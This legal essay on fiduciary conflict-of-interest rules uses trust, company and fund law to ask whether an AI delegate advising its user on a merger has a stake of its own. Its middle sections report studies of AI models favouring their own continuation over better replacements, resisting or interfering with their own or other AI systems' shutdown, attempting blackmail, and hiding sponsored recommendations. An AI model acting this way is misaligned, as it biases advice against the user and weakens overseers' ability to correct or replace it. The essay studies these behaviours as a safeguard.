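Suppose that under the best-interest rule judges uphold 80 per cent of the good deals that reach them and 20 per cent of the bad ones. His expected gain rises to $90,000 from a good deal and $60,000 from a bad one, so the rule makes both more attractive, but the good deal much more so. If judges instead upheld half of each kind, he would expect $75,000 from either, and the rule would encourage bad deals as much as good ones. The case for the best-interest rule therefore depends heavily on how well judges can tell good deals from bad ones.

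Langbein expects few trustees to act without a court's approval and rely on the defence later. A trustee who knows about the defence will also know that getting approval first is safer, because a judge who disagrees with him afterwards will hold him liable. Langbein compares this to the law of wills, where some states now let judges uphold a will despite a harmless mistake in how it was signed, and nobody has started signing wills carelessly in order to rely on this. He cites an Israeli judge who reported that a similar reform had reduced litigation, since heirs no longer gained anything by finding technical faults.

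The comparison with wills is weaker than it looks, because someone who signs a will badly gains nothing from the mistake, whereas a trustee who skips court approval may get the trust's house. Langbein gets better support from Boxx's point about the Uniform Trust Code, which already uses a rebuttable presumption for some deals. Boxx argues that professional trustees are so cautious that a presumption they can rebut would probably deter them almost as much as one they cannot.

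Leslie's objection goes beyond individual deals. She argues that fiduciary duties work best when people regard them as moral norms as well as legal rules. Medieval landowners used to transfer land to someone they trusted, on the understanding that he would later pass it to a person they chose. The common-law courts gave no remedy if he kept it, so the Lord Chancellor began to make such people do what their consciences already required. The duty of loyalty grew out of this practice.

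If trustees may profit whenever a deal is good for the beneficiary, Leslie expects some of them to test the limits of what is acceptable, and settlors to spend more money working out what they can rely on. She also writes that Langbein's test would deal a "fatal blow" to loyalty as a moral norm, which is much harder to believe than her milder prediction of more opportunism "at least at the margins".

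Langbein would reply that the strict rule already has so many exceptions that it is "increasingly fictional" to call it the norm. If Leslie is right, these exceptions should have caused some of the harm she predicts, and there are at least a few bad examples. Langbein mentions lawsuits accusing banks of moving trust money into their own mutual funds without enough regard for the beneficiaries. One of these suits cost First Union $23 million. He cites the lawsuits to show that trustees still face liability under the exceptions, but Leslie could cite them as evidence of what happens when the law is relaxed.

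### The example of company law

American courts once applied the strict rule to company directors too, so a company could undo any contract with one of its directors. During the late nineteenth and twentieth centuries, courts and legislatures replaced that rule with a procedure.

Suppose a furniture company wants to rent a warehouse that belongs to one of its directors. The director must tell the other directors that he owns it, along with anything else that matters. Those with no stake in the lease then decide whether it is fair to the company. In some states, if he skips these steps and someone sues, he has to prove that the lease was fair. By 2002, 34 states had statutes under which approval by informed, disinterested directors kept a conflicted deal from being automatically voidable.

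The change suited companies because directors are often also suppliers, lenders or customers, and a ban would have ruled out many useful contracts. Langbein infers that trust law could also manage without the strict rule, although he accepts that success in one field does not prove it would succeed in the other.

The main difference is that a company has several directors, while an American trust usually has only one trustee. With a sole trustee, no disinterested person is in place to approve the deal, so under Langbein's rule the first one to consider it may be a judge, years later. This gap is serious because disinterested approval is the central safeguard in the corporate procedure.

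There is a partial solution in England, where trusts more often have several trustees. Lawyers there have started adding terms that let the trustees without a conflict approve a deal after the conflicted trustee has disclosed everything. But Langbein quotes a warning from Melvin Eisenberg, a scholar of company law, that directors are unlikely to be as wary of a colleague as they would be of a stranger.

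Shareholders can also sell their shares if they dislike how directors behave, and an outsider can buy a badly run company and replace its management. Neither remedy exists for most trusts. Leslie relies on this difference to argue that markets may discipline company directors but put no significant pressure on trustees. Langbein agrees that the difficulty of leaving a trust helps explain why trust rules are stricter.

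### Banks and relatives

Britain and America let almost anyone be a trustee, whereas Japan allows only a small number of licensed financial institutions. An uncle who manages money for his niece may never have heard of the sole-interest rule. Langbein expects his defence to help trustees like him most, because a bank will usually get a court's approval first.

Leslie (2006), in *Common Law, Common Sense*, proposed separate rules for professional and amateur trustees. Boxx sets out Leslie's reasoning to answer it. Leslie would keep the strict rule for professionals because beneficiaries cannot easily spot a bank's dealings with its own affiliates in complicated statements. She would let amateurs defend a deal they made in good faith, because their self-dealing is easier to notice and a rule they have never heard of cannot deter them.

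Boxx agrees that the two groups need different treatment but doubts that relatives are easier to watch. Some families hardly speak, and an old quarrel can lead a trustee to keep quiet or mislead the others. Even a well-meaning relative may lack the time or skill to explain what he is doing. Boxx would instead make it easier for beneficiaries to replace one bank with another, and let relatives plead good faith only where the trust's setup suggests that the settlor expected such dealings.

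The table applies these views to a trustee who buys the trust's house for himself without permission.

| | If the trustee is a bank | If the trustee is a relative |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional rule | The beneficiary can undo the sale | The beneficiary can undo the sale |
| Langbein | The sale stands if the bank proves it was prudent and best for the beneficiary | The same, judged by the standard of a prudent amateur |
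| Leslie | The beneficiary can undo the sale | The sale stands if the relative acted in good faith |
| Boxx | The beneficiary can undo the sale and could replace the bank more easily | The sale stands only if the settlor expected such dealings and the relative acted in good faith |

Langbein and Leslie both want to protect the honest uncle. Leslie criticizes Langbein's best-interest rule, but her own test would be more lenient toward amateurs, because the uncle would only need to have meant well. Under Langbein's rule, he would lose if a sensible amateur would have seen that the sale was a mistake.

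### The rule in 2026

Trust law has adopted Langbein's proposal only in part. The Uniform Trust Code keeps the strict rule for a trustee who buys for himself, but it applies a rebuttable presumption to dealings with relatives and affiliated companies, which Langbein says is exactly the change he wants for every conflict.

Leslie and Boxx disagree about how much the code changed. Leslie argues that it practically abolishes the strict rule for banks, because most of a bank's self-dealing is with its affiliates. Boxx replies that the older law was less strict than it sounds, because courts first asked whether the trustee had a substantial interest in the other party, and if not, they examined the deal only for prudence. Under the code, the trustee has to justify every deal with a related party, however distant the connection. Boxx thinks this means proving that the deal was in the beneficiaries'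 best interest. But that standard comes from the official comments, which the commissioners who approved the code did not vote on. The code's text requires only that the conflict did not affect the deal.

Some courts were weighing fairness in conflict cases long before the code. *Self Dealing Trustees and the Exoneration Clause* notes that New York's highest court approved of this in the *Rothko* case. Langbein complains that two law school textbooks cite such decisions as if the strict rule covered only outright self-dealing, since he thinks it also covers conflicts of interest.

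Advisor Perspectives' *John Langbein Awarded the Frankel Fiduciary Prize* (2019) reports that Langbein still called the sole-interest rule "very harsh". He added that an enormous amount of conflicted activity happens anyway, because the terms of a trust can alter the rule.

The traditional rule still has defenders. In JD Supra's *Sole Interest or Best Interest*, a commentator complains that academics are trying to "water down the fiduciary principle" and thinks they have had more success with agents than with trustees. The commentator cites a uniform statute on powers of attorney, which protects an agent who benefits from an act as long as it was carefully done and best for the principal.

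## What counts as an AI delegate's own stake in merging

Under both the sole-interest and best-interest rules, a beneficiary first has to prove a conflict of interest. That is easy if a trustee has bought the trust's house, because a person can clearly gain from owning a house. By merging, Ana's delegate would get a better chance of surviving its next replacement and ten times the computing power. It is much less clear whether a loyalty rule should count these as gains to the delegate.

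### Three kinds of stake

An AI system has a welfare stake in a merger if the merger could make the system itself better or worse off. Some philosophers think that only a conscious being can be better or worse off. Others think it is enough to have desires that events can satisfy or frustrate. Nobody has a test that would settle whether Ana's delegate qualifies on either view.

A functional stake is a trained tendency to favour the system's own continuity, capability or resources. Suppose two mergers are equally good for Ana, but only one preserves the delegate's memory. If the delegate reliably rates that one higher, it has a functional stake, whether or not anything matters to it. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) measures a similar tendency. It defines self-preservation as a tendency to resist shutdown or modification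 even when this conflicts with the assigned objective, which implies nothing about consciousness.

A derived stake belongs to someone other than the delegate, usually the company that trained or runs it. The company can gain from a merger, for example by charging the joint agent's users, but it is hard to find out whether this interest has affected the advice Ana gets.

A delegate can have any one of these without the others. A system might be harmed by deletion and still do nothing to avoid it, while a system with no inner life might argue hard against its own replacement. A delegate with no welfare and no tendency to resist replacement might still belong to a company that makes money whenever its users merge.

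### Why bent judgement is enough

In the 1896 English case *Bray v. Ford*, Lord Herschell described the rule against conflicts of interest as a precaution rather than a rule based on morality. He saw a danger that, "human nature being what it is", personal interest would sway a fiduciary. Software has no human nature, so on this reasoning the rule might not apply to an AI delegate.

Deterrence, the usual modern justification for strict fiduciary liability, fits an AI system no better. *Fiduciary Duties, Conflict of Interest, and Proper Exercise of Judgment* (Valsan 2016) notes that an English appeal judge explained this strictness in 2005 by borrowing Voltaire's joke that the English killed an admiral now and then to encourage the others. A delegate has no money to lose and cannot learn from another delegate's lawsuit, although its maker can.

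Valsan prefers a different justification for the strict rules. On this view, a conflict of interest exists when someone who must exercise judgement for another person has an interest that tends to interfere with that judgement. The interference affects even honest people who try to set their interest aside, and nobody can adequately measure or correct it. The strict rules therefore protect the beneficiary's right to the fiduciary's best judgement. Valsan relies on research into human psychology, so whether anything similar happens in AI systems is an empirical question. But the justification doesn't require desire, temptation, guilt or fear, only something that distorts judgement.

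Ana is just as badly advised if the delegate doesn't feel the tendency behind its advice. Someone could object that Valsan's definition uses the word "interest", and that only a being with a welfare can have one, but that objection seems to me to be only about word choice.

A more serious objection is that every error would then become disloyalty. A delegate that rounds figures up, or prefers whichever offer it read first, also has biased judgement, but lawyers would call that a failure of care. A functional stake differs because the error depends on the delegate's own prospects. The people organising a merger could make the error bigger by promising the delegate more computing power, much as they could bribe a trustee. They could also exploit a habit of rounding up, but such promises would not strengthen it.

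### The argument that most goals favour survival

Theory gives a reason to expect functional stakes even if nobody trains them in. Whatever a capable agent is trying to achieve, it will usually have a better chance if it keeps running, has more resources and keeps the same goal, so it has a reason to seek these things as means. Migliarini and colleagues trace the argument to Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2014. Bostrom added that intelligence can accompany almost any goal, so even a benign system might resist shutdown if it calculated that it had to keep running to succeed. In 2021 Alex Turner and colleagues gave a mathematical version, in which the best policies in a simplified model of decision-making tend to keep options open.

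The argument is about what would be useful to an agent that plans well towards a fixed goal. It doesn't establish that training produces such agents, and a result about optimal policies is weak evidence about a language model trained to imitate text and then on human ratings. The goal also matters, since an agent that has to book one flight and then stop gains nothing by surviving afterwards.

A delegate's goal is open-ended, which makes it closer to the case Omohundro and Bostrom had in mind. But if its goal is for Ana to do well and a better system is available, that goal gives the delegate a reason to accept replacement. I think this is the best reply to the argument, but the delegate would judge the new system by its own current idea of what is good for Ana, so it might rate a successor with a more accurate idea as worse.

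So the argument provides a reason to look for functional stakes in actual systems, and several research teams have done so.

### Experiments on replacement

Training can produce a functional stake. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes training models to treat their continued operation as worth preserving. In one version, the training answers gave the model's own reasons for wanting to continue. In another, the answers still recommended continuing and listed practical losses, but left out the first-person reasons. The models then talked with another AI for up to eight turns in each of 36 new scenarios, and a judge scored the results from 1 to 10. The first-person version produced the strongest self-preservation.

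These models learned to cite the loss of accumulated context, adjustment to the user, working relationships and unfinished work. Ana might care about all of these. A delegate defending its own survival could therefore argue entirely from her interests, and some of its claims would be true.

Migliarini and colleagues tested models that had no special training. They generated 1,000 scenarios in which an organisation is deciding whether to replace one AI system with another that scores slightly higher on standard tests. Each model answered every scenario twice, once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement, and the scores were the same both times.

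| Answer as the system in use | Answer as the replacement | How the researchers classify it |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | Switch | Consistent |
| Stay | Stay | Consistent |
| Stay | Switch | Self-preservation |
| Switch | Stay | Against itself both times |

The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in the third row. Of the 23 models, 13 scored above 40 per cent. The non-reasoning version of Grok-4-fast scored 77.7 per cent, GPT-5.2 scored 61.3 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3.5 per cent. A model choosing at random would score 25 per cent, but its results would fall in the fourth row just as often. The researchers report that fourth-row results were extremely rare, so chance does not explain the high rates.

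The bias was strongest when the replacement was less than two points better. Models invented drawbacks of switching that the scenario had not mentioned when they played the system in use, and dismissed the same drawbacks when they played the replacement. Longer reasoning reduced the bias, with Qwen3-8B's bias score falling from 85.6 per cent without its reasoning mode to 41.6 per cent with it. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may behave differently.

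The experiment does not show that these models care about surviving. The researchers told each model which system it was, and a model that argues for whichever side it is assigned would score high. Half of the measure is about getting installed, which has nothing to do with avoiding shutdown. But a delegate will also know which system it is, and if that is enough to bias its advice, Ana has the problem a loyalty rule is meant to address, whatever the explanation.

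The bias fell when the researchers described the new system as a continuation of the old one, and rose when they described it as a competitor. If this carries over to delegates, Ana's delegate might oppose an ordinary upgrade that would serve her better and welcome a merger that would serve her worse, because its memory and goals would continue in the joint agent.

Earlier experiments produced more dramatic behaviour, including attempted blackmail by models facing shutdown, but their interpretation is disputed. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that a Google DeepMind team found those results came largely from prompts that stressed the importance of achieving the goal. The risk fell almost to nothing without such wording, which the team noted companies hardly ever use. Migliarini and colleagues mention a similar exchange from 2025, when Senthooran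 Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda suggested that conflicting instructions might explain a reported case of shutdown resistance.

These criticisms weaken the claim that today's models have a general drive to survive. They are less reassuring about delegates, because a person who hands over her contracts and savings might well tell the delegate that nothing matters more than looking after them.

*How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) offers a more sceptical reading. It tested 12 models and found that longer, more elaborate prompts increased the language of self-preservation in 10 of them. It explains that people have written a great deal about pleading for their lives, and that a long prompt makes this kind of text a more likely continuation. This is a good reason to doubt that the models have a welfare stake. It does not count against a functional stake, because the models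 have the tendency even if they learned it from human writing.

### Favouring other AI systems and the maker

A merger would also affect the other delegates, and some models seem to favour other AI systems. Kahn describes an experiment by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which models worked for a fictional company. Each had a routine task that, if done honestly, would have led to another AI system's shutdown. All seven models protected the other system at significant rates, though nobody had told them to. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a later account, reports the same result for eight models.

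Gemini 3 Flash acted to prevent the shutdown of a system it had worked well with in 99.7 per cent of trials. The presence of another system also affected how the models treated their own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro interfered with its own in 31 per cent of trials when another system was present and in 1 per cent otherwise. Claude Haiku 4.5, unlike the rest, refused the task openly and argued that the other system deserved an appeal. That is a far better failure for the user, who knows about the objection and can overrule it.

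Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that her team doesn't know why this happens. Possible explanations include role-playing, imitation of the training data and an over-broad idea of harm from safety training. The fictional setting makes role-playing plausible, but the team also saw the behaviour in a model running inside ordinary software for building agents.

A delegate that recommended a merger for the other delegates' sake would break the duty of loyalty without gaining anything. Ana's delegate could be biased toward the other delegates even if it did not care about its own future.

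Models also seem to favour the companies that made them. In the word-association tests of *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), they overwhelmingly paired positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives rather than those of competitors. Familiarity may explain this, as well as models' tendency to rate their own writing above that of other models. Using real published test scores, Migliarini and colleagues found that models favoured members of their own product family. Associating a company's name with good words doesn't show that a model would recommend a bad merger to please that company, but a delegate might be too ready to join a joint agent from its own maker.

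A company can also instruct its model to favor the company's interests. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (Cheong, Hua and colleagues) cites a 2026 study of 23 language models that gave commercial recommendations. Most of the models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and hid the sponsorship. Some promoted payday loans when the operator's instructions told them to. A model can do this without any self-preference, and of the experiments here, this study comes closest to showing a derived stake affecting advice.

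### Whether models have interests at all

An earlier version of the same work, *Agents Aren't Agents*, holds that AI models have no self-preserving motives. Human agents are naturally self-interested, and the law of agency restrains them with duties and the threat of liability. An AI agent has no reputation, property or freedom to protect, so one might conclude that it would be more faithful than any human agent.

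The paper rejects that conclusion. A model's behaviour depends on the companies that train and host it, the developer who builds a product around it and the user who instructs it. It has no natural state apart from their rules, so its loyalty is divided from the start. A model loyal only to its user would have to ignore its safety rules, and would help with crimes if she asked.

The paper assumes that AI models have no motives of their own, but the experiments on replacement make that look too simple. The assumption may well be true if a motive has to be felt, but many models seem to have motives in the sense of something that influences their choices. The argument about divided loyalty holds under either definition.

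That argument must be narrowed before it can identify a stake in a merger. A safety rule that stops the delegate from helping Ana commit fraud divides its loyalty, but gives it no reason to prefer one merger to another. The controllers who matter are those who would gain or lose by the merger, such as a host that would supply the joint agent's computing power. Riedl and Desai, whose shopping agent overpaid because of its company's deal with a seller, similarly distinguish loyalty from alignment in general.

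Strangers can influence a delegate too. Cheong and colleagues report a study in which AI agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal information after an urgent request from someone other than their owner. The agents gained nothing, and their makers presumably didn't want this to happen. If an outsider talked Ana's delegate into a merger this way, they would be exploiting its carelessness, so Ana's complaint would be about care and authority.

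### Motive or position

Lawyers disagree about whether a fiduciary is disloyal because of their motive or because of the position they have put themselves in. What Ana would have to prove about an AI delegate depends on which test applies. If the test is position, she would need to show only how the merger benefited the delegate or its maker, but if it is motive, she would have to show what produced the recommendation.

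English law requires fiduciaries to account for profits they make out of their position. The UK Supreme Court's press summary of *Rukhadze and others (Appellants) v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another (Respondents)* (2025), a case about unauthorised profits, describes this requirement as one form of the duty of loyalty. According to 4 New Square's *The no-profit rule and but-for causation* (2025), the profit only needs a sufficient link to the duty, and it makes no difference whether the principal would have earned the same profit or would have agreed to let the fiduciary keep it. The judges did not all agree on how the rule works. Wilde's *The nature of the fiduciary 'No Profit' rule* (2025) examines their differences and how Lionel Smith's book on loyalty influenced the case.

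Lionel Smith argued in an earlier paper that loyalty is a matter of motive. Stephen Smith (2024), in *The Deed Not the Motive*, replies that the law should not be concerned with loyalty at all, only with whether the fiduciary has done the job, such as carrying out the terms of the trust. He adds that in most fiduciary relationships it isn't possible to act loyally or disloyally. Lionel Smith, in *The Cough Drops on Loyalty*, answers that this misses what is distinctive about acting for others, which the law cannot treat with the tools it uses when people act for themselves.

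Stephen Smith's view would suit an AI delegate because nobody would have to look for its motives, but the view works best where the job is definite. If Ana had told her delegate to renew a lease at no more than last year's rent, anyone could check whether it had. Instead, she told it to look after her affairs. Whether a merger does that is a matter of judgement, and a stake can affect that judgement.

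Galoob and Leib (2018), in *Fiduciary Loyalty, Inside and Out*, offer a way to combine motive and position. They accept that forbidden conduct is enough for a breach, even if the motive is pure, but argue that it isn't necessary, because a fiduciary can also breach the duty through how he deliberates.

One example is the *Nine Systems* case in Delaware. In 2002 the controlling shareholders of a start-up increased their share through a refinancing that valued it at $4 million, and the other shareholders' holding fell from 26 per cent to 2 per cent. When the company sold for $175 million four years later, the other shareholders sued. The court found that the company had been worth almost nothing in 2002, so the price had been more than fair. It still found a breach of fiduciary duty, because the valuation was a few handwritten scribbles and the controlling group had kept the only independent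 director away by meeting on Jewish holidays.

Galoob and Leib also discuss the saboteur, who works against his principal without gain to himself or anyone else. A test of position would miss him, and it would also miss a delegate whose training left it prone to giving Ana bad advice that benefits no one.

Their most useful idea for AI delegates is sensitivity. A clock stopped at eight is right at eight o'clock, but you can't learn the time from it because it always shows eight. Similarly, a delegate that recommends every merger offering it a longer life will sometimes be right. To check whether her delegate does this, Ana could keep its prospects fixed and change how good the merger is for her, then do the reverse. Its advice should change in the first case and not in the second.

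A delegate's maker can run copies of it on the same offer with different facts, which is roughly what Migliarini and colleagues did. No court can do this with a human trustee. Nobody could send the trustee in *Keech* back to the landlord with no hope of getting the lease himself. Such tests would make an AI delegate's bias much easier to detect than a person's, but a model may recognise a test, and results can vary from run to run. One of the 23 models, Qwen3-30B-Thinking, had an average rate of 33.2 per cent with a standard deviation of 14 points. Ana would usually have to rely on the maker to run the test, and the maker may have a stake of its own.

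### Four versions of Ana's delegate

Suppose first that Ana's delegate is indifferent to its survival and its budget, and would give the same advice if the merger offered it nothing. On a strict test of position, it still gains, just as a trustee who doesn't care about money gains when he buys the house cheaply. But the trustee ends up richer, whereas if a delegate has no welfare and no tendency to favour itself, a larger computing budget benefits it only in the sense that a new roof benefits a house. I think such a delegate has no stake of its own, and the only remaining concerns are the interests of its maker and of other delegates.

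It is hard to know whether a delegate is like this. Its own assurance is weak evidence, since Migliarini and colleagues argue that safety training may teach models to deny such motives while still acting on them. A test like the one just described would be much better evidence, but it would have to be repeated after every significant update.

A delegate might instead value capability only because it helps Ana. In *Motives and Fiduciary Loyalty*, Galoob and Leib accept that fiduciaries have mixed motives, since most work for pay, but require that those motives be compatible with giving the other person's interests robust weight for their own sake. This delegate seems to meet that standard, because it cares about Ana directly and about computing power only as a means.

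The delegate's estimate of 108 for Ana already includes whatever the computing power would do for her. If the delegate gives the power any further weight, it is counting the same benefit twice or valuing the power for its own sake. The smaller merger is a good test because it would give Ana 112 and the delegate nothing. A delegate that cares about capability only for her sake would choose it. If a delegate chose the merger worth 108 to her and explained that a bigger budget would let it serve her better in the long run, it might be right, but she would have to trust its claim, and the joint agent would be spending that budget on 1,001 people.

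In another version, the delegate has no tendency to favour itself, but its maker will run the joint agent and earn $2 a month from each principal, or $2,002 a month from this merger. The maker plainly has a derived stake, and could influence the advice through training or instructions. It could also leave the delegate's judgement alone and control which invitations reach it. If it withheld the offer from the group of 50, the delegate would honestly recommend the merger with 1,000 others as the best one available. Tests of the delegate would reveal nothing wrong, so someone would have to examine the maker's conduct. Whether the maker itself owes Ana a duty is a separate legal question.

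A derived stake can also be a stake in not merging. A maker whose customers would leave for a rival's joint agent has a reason to want its delegates to advise against merging.

Finally, the merger might preserve none of the delegate's goals. A delegate with a functional stake would then tend to advise Ana to stay out, and she might lose her 8 per cent. The conflict rules would help her little, because they let a beneficiary undo a transaction and there would be no transaction to undo. She would have to complain that the delegate had been careless in passing up a good offer. If the delegate recommended the merger anyway, and its maker did not stand to gain, its advice would deserve more trust than usual, as a witness's testimony against his own interest does.

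But the delegate's main goal is supposed to be serving Ana. If that goal would not survive the merger, the joint agent might not serve her as the delegate did, which would be a loss to her as well. A delegate that resisted the merger for that reason would be doing its job. It would have a stake of its own only if it also resisted losing goals that did nothing for her. Its maker can reduce such a stake before any merger comes up. Kahn reports that Anthropic tells its Claude models it will try to preserve the weights even of models it no longer offers. A delegate that could count on similar protection for its memory and goals would have less to fear from replacement and less to gain from a merger that promised to save it.

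## Fiduciaries who gained by combining or handing over their clients' affairs

Banks, fund managers and pension trustees have all had to decide whether to combine their clients' property with other people's, or hand it to a new manager, when they stood to gain from doing so. Ana's delegate is more like them than like a trustee who buys a house. American law first forbade most of these gains and later allowed many of them on conditions, some of which would be hard to meet in Ana's case.

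### Banks that pooled their trusts

A trustee must keep each trust's property apart from its own and from that of other trusts. Langbein explains that this rule supports the duty of loyalty. A bank that bought shares for itself and its trusts in one account could wait to see which shares did well and then claim those as its own. If it mixed two trusts, it could assign the better shares to whichever beneficiary it preferred.

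The ban on mixing trusts' money hurt small trusts, which rarely had enough to spread their risk across many investments. The first common trust fund, an in-house fund in which a bank invested the money of many trusts together, opened in 1927. A model statute of 1938 exempted these funds from the ban, and 34 states had adopted it by the time Langbein wrote.

Banks could gain from pooling even without charging for it. Some courts had excused the banks' earlier practice of dividing mortgages among trusts on the ground that the bank added no markup. Langbein finds this unconvincing, because a bank with a good investment record attracts customers and can charge more. A bank that made a mortgage loan also carried the risk until it placed every piece with a trust, so it had a reason to place them all.

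New York requires banks to account regularly to a court for their common trust funds, and the court can appoint guardians to speak for the beneficiaries. Langbein dismisses the procedure as make-work for lawyers with political connections, but it lets someone other than the bank examine the funds.

The bank's gain became more direct when mutual funds replaced common trust funds, because the bank could then earn fees from the fund as well as from the trusts. Mutual funds also take money from the public, so they can grow much larger, and they publish a price every day. In 1996 Congress let banks convert their common trust funds into mutual funds tax-free.

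Suppose a bank charges a $500,000 trust 1 per cent a year, or $5,000, and then moves the money into its own mutual fund, which charges 0.6 per cent, or $3,000. If the bank does not lower its trustee's fee, the beneficiary pays $8,000 a year and pays twice for some of the investment work.

Under Section 802(f) of the Uniform Trust Code, a trustee's investment in its own mutual fund "is not presumed to be affected by a conflict", so the beneficiary cannot undo it just by pointing to the extra fees. The trustee must still invest prudently, which includes comparing the fund's costs and results with those of rival funds, and must tell beneficiaries every year about certain payments it receives from the fund. Under an official comment, the trustee also may not put its own interests first.

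Under section 802(f), the beneficiary has to prove that the bank did something wrong, and the bank doesn't need her consent beforehand. This is more generous to trustees than Langbein's own proposal, which would put the burden of proof on the bank. Boxx thinks the code relaxes the duty of loyalty only where convenience far outweighs risk. That may be true of a large, cheap fund with a published price, but it is less obviously true of the $8,000 trust.

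### Lazard's fund and Moody's

Judge Friendly (1971) recounts in *Rosenfeld v. Black* that Lazard Freres, an investment bank, set up a mutual fund in 1958 and managed it for a fee. Investors could return their shares for cash, less a 1 per cent charge, and many did. By 1967 the fund had shrunk from 8.5 million shares to 5.3 million and held about $85 million in assets. It needed new investors, but Lazard did not want to build a sales organisation to find them.

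Lazard approached Dun & Bradstreet, which owned Moody's and was thinking of starting a mutual fund. They agreed to merge Lazard's fund into a new Moody's fund. Each investor would receive shares of equal value, the 1 per cent charge would disappear, and a Moody's company would become the adviser on roughly Lazard's terms.

In a separate agreement, Dun & Bradstreet promised Lazard 75,000 of its own shares. They were trading at more than $37 each, or about $2.8 million in total, though restrictions on selling them made them worth somewhat less to Lazard. In return, Lazard agreed to stay out of the mutual fund business for five years and give Moody's some research and advice. Investors in the fund sued for Lazard's profit, arguing that Dun & Bradstreet was mostly paying Lazard to use its influence over them.

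The investors had approved the merger by 4,269,346 votes to 38,545. The trial judge thought the vote was enough and ended the case without a trial, but the appeal court reversed. Friendly relied on the old principle that a fiduciary may not sell the office for personal gain, which an English court had applied to a trustee in 1856. A fiduciary who recommends a successor must give up any gain from the change, "no matter how deeply or rightly it was convinced" that the choice was the best one.

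The vote did not protect Lazard because nobody had asked the investors to approve the payment it received. Their approval would have counted only if they had known that they could claim the money for themselves. Even then, Friendly doubted that a majority could give up that claim on behalf of the others. The information the investors received also described the 75,000 shares as having a "par value" of $1 each, a nominal figure that might have misled some of them about the size of the payment. The board was not much of a check either, since Lazard had chosen all eight directors.

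Lazard presented the Moody's deal as a rare opportunity. Friendly pointed out that the fund could have joined an established fund with a lower fee, hired a different adviser or managed its own investments. He also worried that Dun & Bradstreet might resist later attempts to cut its fee because it had paid Lazard so much. The options Lazard passed over resemble the smaller merger in Ana's case.

The appeal court sent the case back for a trial about what the 75,000 shares were payment for, without finding that Lazard had sold its position. It did so because it objected to any payment beyond the value of the services Lazard would go on providing. The parties then settled, and Gurfein, in *Rosenfeld v. Black*, had to decide whether to approve the settlement. By then the merger had gone through, and the dispute was about Lazard's gain.

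### When an adviser may keep the money

*Rosenfeld* alarmed fund managers because it seemed to mean that an adviser could not profit from selling its own business. A strict rule could also hurt investors. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had already warned that managers who could not profit from leaving might keep running funds that someone else would run better.

Casey (1972), who chaired the SEC, sent the Senate a draft law that would let advisers keep the money from such a deal on two conditions. For five years afterward, none of the fund's directors, officers or employees could have an interest in the old or new adviser. The deal also could not place an "unfair burden" on the fund, which included taking extra payments from it during the first two years.

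These conditions were meant to control the price without anyone setting it. A buyer would know that independent directors could dismiss it for poor work, so it would not pay much for fees it might lose. If it overpaid anyway, it could not recover the money by, for example, taking commissions when the fund bought and sold shares. The draft also barred directors from considering the purchase price when they judged the new adviser's terms, because an adviser that had overpaid might otherwise cite the price to argue for higher fees.

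Congress passed a weaker version in 1975 as section 15(f) of the Investment Company Act. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §80a–15*, the adviser may keep the proceeds of a sale if at least 75 per cent of the fund's directors are independent of both the old and new advisers for three years and the deal places no unfair burden on the fund. The law keeps the two-year test for unfair burdens and still allows ordinary fees for genuine advice.

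Section 15(f) does not require anyone to show that the new adviser was the best available. The directors and the investors make that judgement. Under other parts of the Act, a sale of the adviser automatically ends its contract with the fund, and both the investors and a majority of the directors who have no interest in the new contract must approve it.

Casey accepted that the court had been right about Lazard, which seemed to have sold its contract with the fund outright while keeping its own firm. The SEC mainly wanted to help advisers that sold their whole business. If a company bought the maker of Ana's delegate, the sale would resemble those Casey had in mind. A delegate that brings Ana into a merger in return for more computing power looks more like Lazard.

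### Mergers of funds with the same manager

A fund manager may also gain by merging two funds it already runs, because it saves the cost of running them separately. American law restricts deals between funds that share a manager, but SEC rule 17a-8 exempts their mergers on certain conditions.

Baker, in *SEC Proposes Rule Easing Fund Mergers*, explains that the original exemption for fund mergers covered only funds whose sole connection was a shared adviser, directors or officers. The SEC proposed widening it in 2001 and later adopted amendments. Under the current rule, before a merger, each fund's directors, including a majority of the independent ones, must conclude that it is in their fund's best interests and will not dilute its investors' holdings.

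The rule also requires fair valuation of the funds' assets, because a small error can move money from one group of investors to the other. Suppose two funds each hold assets worth $10 million, but the manager values the first fund's at $11 million. After the merger, the first fund's investors own 11/21 of a $20 million fund, or about $10.48 million, and the second fund's investors have lost about $480,000.

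Investors must vote on some of these mergers but not all. PolicyRisk's *SEC Seeks to Extend Investment Fund Merger Approval Rule* (2025) reports that about 200 funds a year use the rule and spend around seven hours each on its requirements. Meeting the conditions for a merger therefore seems to take little work, although seven hours is not long if the directors are supposed to doubt the manager's figures.

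### Trustees with reasons to stay apart

In September 1981 the conglomerate LTV offered $45 a share for up to 70 per cent of Grumman, an aircraft maker whose shares had been trading below $28. LTV wanted to combine Grumman with its own aerospace business. The company's pension plan owned 525,000 Grumman shares, and the plan's three trustees were all executives in the Grumman group, including the chairman, John Bierwirth, and the chief financial officer, Robert Freese.

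A takeover could have cost these executives their jobs or their independence. LTV had said that Bierwirth would run the combined aerospace business, but in *Donovan v. Bierwirth*, Friendly (1982) did not think this removed the conflict. He observed that chief executives are often gone within a year of a takeover, and that running a division is not the same as running an independent company.

Grumman's board opposed the offer the day after it opened, and Bierwirth wrote to shareholders asking them not to sell. He and Freese then spent much of the next two weeks fighting the bid. On 7 October the three trustees met, discussed the matter for about half an hour and voted to keep the plan's shares. They also decided the plan should buy more.

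The plan bought 1,158,000 shares for $44.3 million, an average of $38.27 each. On 14 October a court blocked LTV's bid, the price fell, and the new shares were soon worth about $32.5 million. The US Secretary of Labor sued the trustees under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), the federal law on private pensions.

ERISA requires pension trustees to act "solely in the interest" of the plan's members, but it also lets company executives serve as trustees and lets a plan hold some of the company's shares. Friendly concluded that trustees may make a decision that incidentally benefits themselves or their company if they first investigate carefully and impartially, and reasonably conclude that the decision is best for the members. They must also avoid positions where they cannot do this.

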